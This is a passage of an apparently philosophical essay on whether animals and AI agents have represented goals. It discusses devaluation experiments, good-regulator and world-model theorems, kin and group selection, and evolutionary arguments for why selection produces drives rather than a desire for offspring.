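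Devaluation tests have given less consistent results with people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty reported the expected pattern in volunteers who pressed buttons for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five experiments in which longer training failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation. Four laboratories then tried together to produce the effect, and in 2022 Eva Pool and colleagues reported no overall influence of training. Their exploratory analyses suggested that the effect might depend on how stressed the volunteers were.

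People can still form habits despite these failures. In a 2019 experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, people practised pressing particular keys in response to symbols and then had to learn new keys for some of them. They often pressed the old key if they had to respond very quickly, but not if they had a little more time. They had formed a habit, but a slower process that took account of the new rule usually overrode it. Volunteers who know they are in an experiment about snacks may likewise override a habit by thinking before they press.

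The human results also make it harder to interpret a negative result, in which an animal keeps responding after devaluation. The animal may lack a represented goal, or the experimenter may not have made the outcome unattractive enough. With the right controls, a drop in responding is much better evidence for a represented outcome than continued responding is against one.

### A sudden appetite for salt

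Balleine's rats had to learn how a change in their bodies affected the value of food, but rats that run short of salt seem not to need such learning. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed this in 2013 with rats that had never lacked salt. Whenever one lever appeared in the cage, the researchers put an intensely salty solution into the rat's mouth through a tube, and when a different lever appeared, they gave it a sugar solution. The rats could not obtain or avoid either solution by touching a lever. They soon approached the sugar lever and moved away from the salt lever.

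Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats drugs that drained sodium from their bodies and created a strong appetite for salt. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it about as eagerly as they did the sugar lever. They had not tasted salt since becoming sodium-depleted and received none during the test, so they could not have learned from tasting it that they would now like it.

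A stored record that the salt lever was bad cannot explain this change, since it would have kept the rats away. They must have retained some link between the lever and the taste of salt, and their bodily state must have changed how that taste affected them. The same drugs should not have made an unrelated cue for an unpleasant event as attractive.

Nothing else in the experiment requires a richer representation. The rats did not need to know that they lacked sodium or that sodium would keep them alive, or to predict that salt would taste good. They need not even have been trying to get salt when they approached the lever, because touching it had never delivered any. Their behaviour therefore meets something like Dickinson's goal criterion without giving any evidence that they meet his instrumental criterion. It falls somewhere between the stickleback's attack and a planned action. The rats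 represent the taste of salt but probably not its benefit, and a signal from the body determines whether the taste attracts or repels them.

### A model of the world without a goal of its own

Several mathematical results seem to show that any system that controls its surroundings well must contain a representation of them. The oldest comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates regulation with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The hunter has to adjust to changes in the wind, the light and the bird's angle of flight so that the outcome falls within a set of good outcomes, those in which the shot hits the bird.

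For their theorem, however, Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower the less the outcomes vary. They proved that when a regulator has made this entropy as low as possible, all the responses it might give to the same state of the system lead to the same outcome. If two responses led to different outcomes, shifting some probability from one to the other would lower the entropy further. The regulator can therefore use just one response for each state without raising the entropy. Its action then depends only on the state of the system, and in this sense Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system.

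This proof doesn't use the set of good outcomes. Suppose the wind comes from the left or the right equally often, and the hunter hits the bird only if he aims towards the wind. If he tosses a coin to decide, he hits half the time and the entropy is 1 bit. If he always aims towards the wind, he always hits and the entropy is 0. But if he always aims the other way, he always misses and the entropy is still 0, so he is also a perfect regulator by this measure.

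Later writers have criticized the theorem on other grounds. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports complaints that its definitions are loose and that its proof does not clearly establish the main claim. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. The "model" can also be empty, because if one response works best in every state, the simplest regulator always gives that response and ignores the system.

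In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, but they show only that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently. Even a doorstop can be interpreted as having a single, unchanging belief that the door is in one of the states in which it stays open. Virgo and colleagues say that the observer also supplies the goal. They suggest that when a biologist studies an organism, the set of good states may be a fiction that stands in for a hypothesis about the organism's evolutionary history. Such a goal comes from the function of the behaviour, and the theorem gives no reason to look for it inside the animal.

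*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about what an agent has learned. A world model here is an estimate of the probability that each action in each state will lead to each other state. The agent chooses actions based on the goal it is given and what has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For goals up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

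The proof works by giving the agent a choice and observing which option it takes. Suppose a robot on an icy floor ends up on the right 75% of the time when it tries to go right. A researcher gives it the goal of trying ten times and succeeding either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and its first action commits it to one of these options. When *r* is 7, an optimal robot chooses "more than 7", which has a 53% chance. When *r* is 8, it switches to "at most 8", which has a 76% chance. A researcher who knew nothing about the ice could infer from this switch that the robot's success rate is between about 74% and 84%.

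In general, if *P* is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

With *P* = 0.75 and *δ* = 0.1, the bound is about 0.20 for goals of depth 11 and 0.06 for depth 101. An agent that is competent at longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and fell with depth at about the predicted rate.

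The original theorem applied only to agents that do not randomize and can observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, although for randomizing agents *δ* must be below one half and the estimates are less accurate. The agent must still be able to pursue goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. An instinct that works as a chain of local triggers may not need one either.

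The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information but, as Richens and colleagues note, not that the agent uses it to plan. In Dennett's terms, the model might be only tacit, since an outsider can recover it by asking the right questions even if no part of the agent reads it.

The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given. Researchers can work out a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, or a goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues work out the model from the policy and the goals, which the researcher supplies. An agent that can follow many instructions must register which one it has received, so it plausibly has a state that stands for its current goal. Like the engineer's adjustable rod, that state gets its content from whoever sets it. The theorem does not show that the agent would have any goal if nobody gave it one. Researchers also cannot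 run the procedure on a hen, because they cannot instruct her to hatch exactly three eggs.

### Goals that combine

David Abel, one of Richens's co-authors, later wrote *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) with the psychologist Mark Ho. Abel and Ho treat goals as representations with two main properties. Goals steer behaviour towards whatever makes success more likely, and they combine with other goals and with new knowledge. A runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon and to avoid injury can form the goal of finishing it uninjured, and will then increase her training more gradually. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch. Abel and Ho do not offer these properties as a strict definition, but they use them to distinguish goals from habits, which may not be rational, and from desires, which may not affect behaviour.

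They also cite devaluation experiments as a test of whether an animal's knowledge combines with its goal. In their example, a rat stops going to a place in a maze after an experimenter has moved the water elsewhere. Strictly, moving the water changes what the rat's action achieves but not the value of water, so the example is closer to Dickinson's instrumental criterion than to the 1981 experiment.

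Combining goals differs from combining behaviours. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows the best route to a large cheese via a small blue one and the best route via a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might take the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals and then find a new route.

Abel and Ho borrow the terms syntax and semantics from linguistics to separate the form of a goal from its meaning. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, researchers express a goal as numbers attached to situations and actions. A reward of 7 has meaning only through how the whole set of rewards ranks policies, which are ways of choosing actions, so different numbers can express the same goal.

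Some goals cannot take this form at all. Suppose that a robot passes through room A and then room B, turning left or right in each, and that its task is to turn the same way both times. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for a turn in each room, with a subscript for the direction. The total for left-left plus the total for right-right is

(*a*_L + *b*_L) + (*a*_R + *b*_R),

which is also the total for left-right plus the total for right-left. Both matching policies therefore cannot score higher than both mismatched ones. Abel and Ho describe a theorem that such a case exists for any finite environment of the standard kind, if the rewards depend only on the current situation and not on what happened earlier. A person can state the task in a few words, but rewards of this form cannot express it.

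A goal's form affects what a system can pursue, but the theorem about world models does not address what form an agent's goals take internally. Richens and colleagues build their goals from sub-goals using a logical language, which makes the goals easy to combine. An agent that responds correctly to many such combinations probably represents them in some structured way, but its format could be quite different from the researchers' language.

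Animals could also be tested for whether they combine goals. A hen that is both hungry and broody leaves her nest to feed and then returns, but this could happen because one drive outweighs the other for a while. After the hen has been away briefly, an experimenter could offer her two paths back to the nest, a short bare one and a longer one that passes a little food, and place a larger amount of food farther off, in a direction leading away from the nest. Hunger alone would send the hen to the larger supply, and broodiness alone would send her along the bare path. If she took the longer path back, she might be combining the two goals. She would need to represent only the food and the nest to do this, so the result would leave open whether she had any idea of chicks.

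## Whether the end belongs to the species, the gene, the organism or selection

A hen that combined hunger with broodiness would be acting on ends of her own, such as food and the nest. These ends are distinct from the functions of her behaviour, and biologists have disagreed about what those functions serve. Schopenhauer thought instinct serves the species. Others have named the group, the organism or the gene, and some writers describe natural selection itself as if it had an aim.

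### Restraint for the good of the species

In the mid-twentieth century, many ecologists and some ethologists, including Lorenz, assumed that selection produces behaviour that benefits the group or species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, they often failed to notice that selection among individuals does not guarantee this.

The British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards turned the assumption into a theory in 1962. He argued that animals gather in displays that show how dense the population is, and that they breed less when it is crowded. If they all bred as fast as they could, they would run out of food and starve. A speaker on Web of Stories, a website of recorded reminiscences, credits him with realising that this works only if selection favours some groups over others.

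Suppose birds in a colony raise two surviving chicks each if they hold back and three if they don't, and chicks take after their parents. If one bird in 100 breeds without restraint, the ratio of unrestrained to restrained birds grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation. Unrestrained birds make up about 37% of the colony after ten generations and about 97% after twenty. When the food runs out, both kinds go hungry, so the famine does not bring restraint back. Richard Dawkins later called this problem "subversion from within". Wynne-Edwards was aware of it, as Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 4 the Great Reckoning* points out, but he thought selection between groups easily outweighed selection within them. For restraint to last, unrestrained colonies would have to die out and be replaced by restrained ones before the few unrestrained birds in each restrained colony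 took over.

The American biologist George C. Williams replied in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Prosocial World's *Williams’ Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* separates two claims in the book. The theoretical claim is that a trait can evolve for the benefit of a group only through selection between groups, and that selection within groups tends to undermine it. The empirical claim is that selection between groups is almost always the weaker force. The theoretical claim has held up well, but the empirical one could be true of most species and false of some. Williams also warned against mistaking a benefit for a function. A herd of fast deer escapes predators better than a herd of slow ones, but the deer may be fast only because fast deer left more young.

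Infanticide is hard to explain if instincts serve the species. *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates* (Daly and Perry, 2022) describes observations of Hanuman langurs at Abu in India, which the primatologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy published in 1974. These monkeys live in troops of several females and one male. Bachelor males regularly tried to oust the resident male, and whenever one succeeded, nursing infants soon disappeared. Hrdy or a local informant saw the new male attack an infant only a few times, but she inferred that he had killed the others too. A male's time in charge is short, and a mother who loses a nursing infant becomes fertile again sooner. Hrdy therefore suggested that a male who kills infants he is unlikely to have fathered gains time to father his own.

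Some critics thought that human interference made the monkeys behave abnormally. Daly and Perry reply that the killings are too selective and too well timed for that, and that observers have seen males of several species stalk infants and kill them calmly. They also accuse the critics of assuming that natural behaviour must be good or must help the group. That may be true of some critics, but the timing is the better argument. It also counts against the idea that infanticide is a method of population control, which would not need to follow takeovers or spare the male's own young.

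In *Sexual conflict*, a comparison of 260 mammal species, Lukas and Huchard found that infanticide evolves mainly in social species where a few males monopolise reproduction. *Infant Mortality Risk and Paternity Certainty Are Associated with Postnatal Maternal Behavior* attributes 27% of infant deaths in lions and 21% in mountain gorillas to infanticide, so it is not a rare accident in such species.

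Ren, Li and colleagues (2011) partly disagree in *Female Resistance to Invading Males Increases Infanticide in Langurs*. In two species of snub-nosed langur, most experienced mothers who soon accepted the new male kept their infants, and the researchers suggest that infant deaths may be more accidental than goal-directed. But their claim is mainly about the male's motivation. Selection could favour males who are violent towards females that resist them, partly because infants die as a result, even if no male aims to kill an infant.

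### Hamilton's rule and the pair of siblings

Selection does not always favour selfish behaviour. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others at a cost to oneself can spread if

*rb* > *c*.

Here *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. Their relatedness, *r*, is the probability that they share a gene because both inherited it from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for full cousins. If an animal gives up one offspring so that a sibling can have three more, *rb* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than the cost of 1, so selection favours helping. If the recipient is a cousin, *rb* is only 0.375, so selection disfavours helping.

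An animal can help its relatives without any idea of relatedness. Birds have an innate tendency to feed the young in their nests, which are usually their own. The cue is the chick's location, so a bird will also feed an unrelated chick in its nest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that cuckoos take advantage of this.

Biologists call this process kin selection, and it seemed to make selection between groups unnecessary. In 1998 the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson revived group selection as part of multilevel selection, which adds up the effects of selection within and between groups. Hamilton's numbers can illustrate their approach if we treat each pair of siblings as a group. Suppose that half of a large population are helpers, that offspring take after their parents, and that everyone would have two offspring if nobody helped. Because siblings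 are related by 1/2, a helper's sibling is also a helper three-quarters of the time.

| Siblings | Share of pairs | Offspring of each helper | Offspring of each non-helper | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two helpers | 37.5% | 4 | – | 8 |
| One of each | 25% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Two non-helpers | 37.5% | – | 2 | 4 |

In every mixed pair the helper has fewer offspring than its sibling, but pairs with more helpers have more offspring in total. Helpers average 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 1 = 3.25 offspring and non-helpers 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 5 = 2.75, so helping spreads. The difference of 0.5 equals *rb* − *c*. If the animals paired at random, helpers would average 2.5 offspring and non-helpers 3.5, and helping would die out.

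The two methods give the same answer here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that they are mathematically equivalent in most if not all cases. The arithmetic therefore can't establish whether helping is "for" the sibling pair or for the genes that its members share. It does show that helpers must benefit other helpers more often than they would by chance, a condition missing from Wynne-Edwards's theory. A colony that feeds restrained and unrestrained birds alike does not meet this condition.

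One can also credit the outcome to genes or to organisms. Dawkins describes genes as competing to leave copies, and treats organisms as the vehicles that carry them. Hamilton instead credits the organism. An animal's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it would have had without its neighbours' influence, plus its effects on their offspring, weighted by relatedness. Leaving out the neighbours' influence prevents an offspring from counting twice, once for its parent and once for the parent's helper.

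Biologists still disagree about which effects of others to leave out of an animal's inclusive fitness. Fromhage and Jennions imagined animals that live in pairs, where one member can raise two offspring only if the other helps. If an animal gets no credit for offspring that depended on help, then breeding is worth 0 and helping is worth 2*r*, so an animal should prefer to help even a very distant relative. They took this as a failure of inclusive fitness and proposed an alternative, "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the effects an animal receives from others. Wild and West (2026) reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that Hamilton left out only influences peculiar to an individual's own surroundings, not those that everyone in the population experiences. Every breeder in the example has a helper, so on their reading breeding is worth 2, and an animal should prefer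 it unless its partner is a clone.

### Unity of purpose

Okasha argues that biologists who attribute goals to an animal, and not only functions to its traits, must assume that the animal has what he calls unity of purpose. This means that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single end, the animal's fitness or inclusive fitness. The assumption is needed because each trait can have its own function, but only a whole organism can pursue a goal. He compares this with a person, and notes that we can say what she is trying to do only if her goals are reasonably consistent and her actions tend to further them.

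By this standard, a male langur that kills infants is a unified agent. The killing harms other members of his troop, but it contributes to the same end as his mating and his fights with rivals.

A trait can evolve because it benefits a chromosome, even if it harms the organism. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, a variant of the X chromosome called SR (for "sex ratio") destroys the sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so males with SR have only daughters. Suppose that an ordinary male has 100 offspring. About 50 are daughters, who inherit his X. If an SR male has only 60 offspring, all 60 inherit his X, so SR gains even though the fly reproduces less. A gene on a non-sex chromosome goes to half his offspring, so it drops from about 50 copies to 30, and his Y goes to none. Most of the fly's traits, such as its mating behaviour, help it to reproduce, but it gains nothing by destroying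 its own sperm.

SR is more than a million years old and other genes should gain by suppressing it, but Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019) report in *Ancient gene drives* that nobody has found one that does. In a related species, suppressors of a similar chromosome spread within a few years of its arrival. SR can take over laboratory populations and drive them extinct, yet its distribution in the wild has stayed much the same for at least 80 years, with a frequency of about 30% near the US–Mexico border and zero in Canada. Price and colleagues suggest that SR may have evolved so many defences against past suppressors that a new one is now very unlikely to arise.

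Okasha's other example is an ant infected with a liver fluke, *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a grazing sheep is more likely to swallow it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging serves its own fitness and its climbing serves the fluke's, so Okasha describes the ant as though it had two incompatible goals. Selection on flukes gave the climb its function, and neither animal needs to represent a sheep.

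He also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that do not carry it. The gene could spread, at least until genes elsewhere in the genome suppressed it, but the killing would reduce the mother's own reproduction. One could explain why the behavior evolved without being able to say what the mouse was "trying" to achieve.

Such conflicts are usually limited because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing them. The cell divisions that produce eggs and sperm, for instance, normally give both copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on. Okasha makes a good case that treating organisms as agents captures a real pattern, which a list of separate functions would miss.

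### Reasons that no one has

Dennett went further and argued that evolved behaviour has reasons, which he called "free-floating rationales", even when no animal has them in mind. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, which benefits it because the other chicks would compete for food. The cuckoo doesn't know this and natural selection doesn't think, but in Dennett's view the reason existed before any biologist worked it out.

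An obvious objection is that a free-floating rationale is just a function under another name. Biologists can already say that pushing out the eggs has the function of removing competitors, and it is unclear what they would learn by adding that there is a reason to remove those competitors. Dennett could answer that a rationale also explains why the behaviour was better than alternatives such as outgrowing the other chicks and taking most of the food. But explaining how selection favoured a trait already requires comparing it with the available alternatives.

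Okasha's defence of goals does not help here, because it depends on how an organism's traits fit together, while a rationale can belong to a single trait. There is a good rationale for destroying Y-bearing sperm from the standpoint of the X chromosome, but not from that of the fly. Anyone who gives a rationale therefore has to say what benefits, just as with a function. The objection seems largely right. The phrase is useful mainly as a reminder that someone can understand the reason for a behaviour even if the animal does not.

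### Whether selection maximises fitness

If no organism needs to have these reasons, it is tempting to attribute them to selection. Mayr denied that selection is purposive in any sense, but biologists often model it as a process of optimisation. The most ambitious attempt to justify this is the "formal Darwinism" of the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen. It starts from the Price equation, which in its simplest form is

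change in a trait's average = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness.

The covariance, Cov, measures how much fitness and the trait vary together. In the earlier flock, the 10% of hens that sat steadily had a fitness of 1.2 and the rest had a fitness of 1.0. The covariance is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and the average fitness is 1.02. The share of steady sitters rises by 0.018/1.02, or about 1.8 percentage points, as before.

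Grafen tries to connect this equation to an optimisation program, a mathematical description of an agent choosing the best available option. Roughly, he wants to prove that selection causes no further change when every organism is doing as well as it could. The agent here is the organism, so even if he succeeded completely, he would show that selection produces organisms that appear to pursue fitness, not that selection itself pursues it.

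The project has not fully succeeded. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* extends the project's Price equation to more complicated populations but does not reach an explicit result about maximisation. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that other quantities predict genetic change accurately in a wider range of models, but they defend inclusive fitness because, they argue, research on social behaviour would be more or less impossible without it. *The inclusive fitness controversy* questions whether selection reliably brings organisms close to an optimum, since the result also depends on chance, the stability of the environment and the genetics of the trait.

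The average fitness of a population often rises. In the flock it goes from 1.02 to about 1.024 in one generation, because steady hens are now more common. But it need not rise when an organism's fitness depends on its neighbours. Suppose some bushes evolve trunks and shade the plants beside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's illustrative fitness values for selfish and altruistic animals fit this case well. Two neighbouring bushes have a fitness of 11 each. When a tree grows beside a bush, the tree has 20 and the bush 0. Two neighbouring trees have only 5 each, because they shade each other and have used energy to grow their trunks.

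A plant does better as a tree whatever its neighbour is, so trees take over. If neighbours are random, average fitness falls from 11 when all the plants are bushes to 9 when half are trees and 5 when all are. A planner with foresight who wanted high fitness would have removed the first tree. Selection cannot do this, because it depends only on how existing variants perform in present conditions. In a laboratory population, selection can even spread the SR chromosome until no males remain.

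A defender of maximisation can reply that the term means something narrower. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* recommends thinking of it in terms of the success of a rare mutant in a population where another strategy is established. A lone bush among trees would have a fitness of 0, while the trees would have 5, so being a tree is best when the others are trees. This reading makes the claim consistent with the example, but it gives up the idea that selection moves a population towards higher fitness, which made maximisation look like a goal.

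The Price equation is not evidence of a purpose either. It would describe the hens equally well if foxes killed the restless ones or if a farmer sold them because he wanted steady sitters. Only the farmer has steady sitters as a represented goal, but the covariance could be the same in both cases. An optimisation model can therefore be accurate even if the process has no aim, which also matters when comparing evolution with AI training.

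### Testing many candidates or steering one course

Part of the confusion comes from using "optimisation" for two kinds of process, which Abram Demski distinguishes in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process tries many candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and keeps the better ones. A control process gets only one attempt, so a heat-seeking missile, for example, has to use what it senses in flight to correct its route.

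Demski counts natural selection as a selection process. It has acted on a great many hens, and its criterion is how many descendants they leave. A hen is closer to a controller. She has one life, and she guides her behavior by her nest, her eggs and the state of her own body. She need not contain the criterion by which her ancestors were selected, because a controller's target can be tacit, as it seems to be in plants, Demski's example. A controller may also contain a selection process, as a chess program does when it examines many moves before making one, but a controller produced by selection need not contain one.

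Selection can still look like control. When soot blackened the trees around English factory towns, dark peppered moths replaced light ones because birds ate the moths they could see. When the air became cleaner, the light moths returned. The population seemed to track the colour of the bark much as a thermostat tracks a temperature. On Flint's definition, one could even call the moths, birds and trees an optimizing system for as long as the bark stayed the same colour, although no part of it compared the moths' colour with the bark and issued a correction.

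Demski is not sure where to draw his distinction between selection and control. He considers defining selection as a process in which only the final result matters, but evolution has no final result, and each organism it tests also has effects while it lives. He also suggests that the distinction may be better suited to classifying ways of analysing a system than to classifying systems themselves. The bushes also fit the distinction poorly. In his standard selection process, trying one candidate does not change how good another is, but each new tree leaves its neighbours worse off. In this respect evolution resembles control, in which earlier moves affect the value of later ones. However, the shade causes this effect, without any mechanism that registers how well the plants are doing and adjusts the next generation accordingly.

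## Why selection builds drives instead of a desire for offspring

Selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but the animals need not have that as a goal. They have evolved hunger, fear, broodiness and sexual desire, and apparently no general wish to leave descendants. The reason is not obvious, because a hen that wanted as many descendants as possible, and understood how to get them, would presumably outbreed a hen that merely liked sitting on eggs.

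In the best-known statement of this view, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that selection shaped for some function. An animal executes one when an evolved mechanism responds to its usual cues, whether or not the response raises fitness on that occasion. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* uses taste as an example. If human taste worked to maximise fitness, we might expect people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins and minerals to start finding lettuce delicious.

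The anthropologist Donald Symons had already defended a similar position in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), which criticised researchers who studied human behaviour by counting people's children. One of them had suggested that a single underlying rule, such as maximising the number of offspring one rears to maturity, could produce the variety of social systems within a species. Symons replied that no such rule can exist in the mind, because it would be like a chess program that consisted only of the instruction to win.

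### Why fitness is a poor guide to action

An animal cannot perceive fitness, only things that tended to go along with it in its ancestors' surroundings. Symons points out that selection could not have designed men's brains to detect a woman's age as such, only visible features that reliably varied with age. He also discusses Margie Profet's hypothesis that nausea in early pregnancy protects the embryo from toxins in food. On this hypothesis, bitter and pungent smells and tastes become repellent while the embryo's organs are forming. A woman would avoid the food because it disgusted her, without needing to know about toxins or even that she was pregnant. The hypothesis is open to dispute, and Symons notes reports of cultures without pregnancy sickness, but it shows how a cue could take the place of information about fitness.

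Fitness also arrives too late for an animal to learn from. A person who eats three meals a day for ten years makes about 11,000 choices of what to eat, but there is only one count of descendants at the end. That count also depends on illness, accidents, mates and other events, so it provides almost no information about whether any particular meal was a good choice. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* states that fitness works on a timescale longer than the life of the animal that has to decide.

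Even an animal that watched only its own offspring would have very little to go on. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine a choice between two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one offspring otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3. An animal that tries each option once, commits to whichever did better and chooses at random after a tie will pick A with probability

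(2/3 × 2/3) + ½ × (2 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 2/3.

The experimenter therefore commits to the worse option one time in three. Its average number of offspring after committing is 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3, or about 1.56, whereas an animal born with a preference for A averages about 1.67. The ratio of animals born with the preference to experimenters grows by about 7% each generation and doubles in about ten. Animals born with the preference don't have to know why A is better, because the preference spread through the results of many ancestors' choices.

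Finally, fitness depends on different actions in different situations. A hungry hen should look for grain, a hen under a hawk should run for cover, and a hen with eggs should stay where she is. These actions have no visible property in common that a single mechanism could detect and pursue. Symons gives the example of people who step out of the way of oncoming trucks. They probably have more children on average than people who don't, but counting the children wouldn't explain how people avoid trucks. General mechanisms for seeing and moving explain that, so the brain doesn't need a truck detector or a calculation of lost descendants.

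Symons's comparison with chess is weaker than it was in 1990. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules and the results of games against itself, without being given a description of a good position. If Symons meant that no system could learn from a general instruction to succeed, he went too far. But animals lack the feedback that such learning requires. AlphaZero played more than 40 million games, each of which ended in a clear result within a few hundred moves, whereas a hen has one life and makes most of her decisions before her grandchicks hatch.

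A typical chess computer has something like a represented goal, because it scores positions and searches for moves that improve the score. Researchers have found states in animals that track energy reserves, salt and pups, but none that tracks expected descendants. This difference undermines a possible objection to the thesis, which is that it confuses how an organism works with why it works that way, just as someone might overlook that a chess computer tries to win by executing instructions. If "maximising expected fitness" means only that behaviour evolved because it raised fitness in the past, Tooby and Cosmides would agree, and the disagreement is about words.

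### What an imperfect decision-maker should want

Economists have modelled part of this argument mathematically, using utility functions that assign numbers to actions as well as outcomes. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people get utility from eating or sex at all, when selection favours reproductive success.

In their model, an animal accepts or rejects an opportunity, such as food in a dangerous place. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*, and if it leaves the food, with probability *q*. It has to estimate both from what it senses. Surviving to reproduce gives it a utility of 1, and eating gives it an extra utility *y*. It eats when

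*y* + (estimated *p* − estimated *q*) > 0.

If *y* is 0, the animal does not enjoy food and eats only as a means to reproducing. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this is best only if the two options are equally good, on average, whenever the animal judges them equal. An animal that interpreted its information perfectly would meet this condition, and any liking for food would make its decisions worse. If eating is usually the better choice when the animal can't decide, selection favours a liking for food that tips those decisions towards eating.

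One of their examples can be worked out in full. Suppose that *q* is always 1/3, and *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The animal perceives *p* exactly, but its impression of *q* is a random guess between 0 and 1. When its two impressions match, *p* is 1/2 on average, so eating is better by 1/6. The best value of *y* is 1/3. The animal is then undecided only when its guess about *q* exceeds *p* by 1/3, and in those cases *p* averages 1/3, the true value of *q*. An animal with no liking for food succeeds 50% of the time, one with *y* = 1/3 succeeds about 52.5% of the time, and one that knew *q* would succeed about 55.6% of the time. The liking for food therefore recovers nearly half of the success lost by not knowing *q*.

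A desire's strength need not be proportional to the importance of its object. If an animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it, a separate desire for courtship adds nothing. Desires have to correct the animal's mistakes in close decisions, so they should be especially strong where the animal's own judgement is a poor guide. Samuelson and Swinkels mention blinking, which people can suppress for only a few seconds and hardly ever have good evidence that they should suppress for longer.

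The model also offers an explanation of temptation. A hunter who has seen the weather and the tracks may know a good deal about whether a particular trip is dangerous. He knows much less about whether he can safely refuse a meal in front of him, since a famine can follow even generations of plenty. So it helps if his beliefs influence the decision to hunt more than the decision to eat. Making uneaten food unpleasant to look at would have this effect, because the discomfort arises only when the food is there. This fits the evidence that hunger works largely by making food and signs of food attractive.

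The result depends on the assumption that the animal uses the same rule to interpret all its information. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that this is unrealistic, but argue that any real brain must be coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets. They add that mutations can easily make a liking for carrots a little stronger or weaker, while building knowledge of vitamin A into a brain would take far more trial and error. This seems right, and is probably the paper's most important point. The model is also limited because its animal values reproductive success from the start. It explains why selection would add a liking for food, but not why a hen would place no value on reproductive success at all. The scarcity of offspring in Robson and Robalino's example helps explain this, because a desire that is so rarely satisfied or disappointed can do little to guide learning.

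Robson and Robalino argue that local conditions change too fast for selection to do without desires and fix the right response to every situation. Ancestral experience can establish that a varied diet is good, but the individual has to find out which hillside has the berries this year. Robson (2001) had already argued in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* that an individual with a suitable utility function can adapt rapidly to probabilities it has never met before. Vromen objects in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson overlooks relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, which includes work on specialised mental mechanisms and simple rules of thumb. The objection has some force for instincts, since a goose can retrieve an egg through a few fixed responses without weighing the egg against anything else. The economists'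 argument therefore applies best where animals must choose flexibly and learn.

### A thirst that adds no fitness

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion by experiment. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished between an artificial agent's internal reward, which it learns from, and its fitness, which they used to judge its performance over its lifetime. They called a reward function optimal if agents learning from it achieved the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

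Their agents lived on a grid of 36 squares, which barriers divided into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners differed between environments. An agent gained one point of fitness for each time step in which it was not hungry, and a meal satisfied it for only one step. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step. The agents learned by trial and error over 75,000 steps, estimating how much future reward each action would bring.

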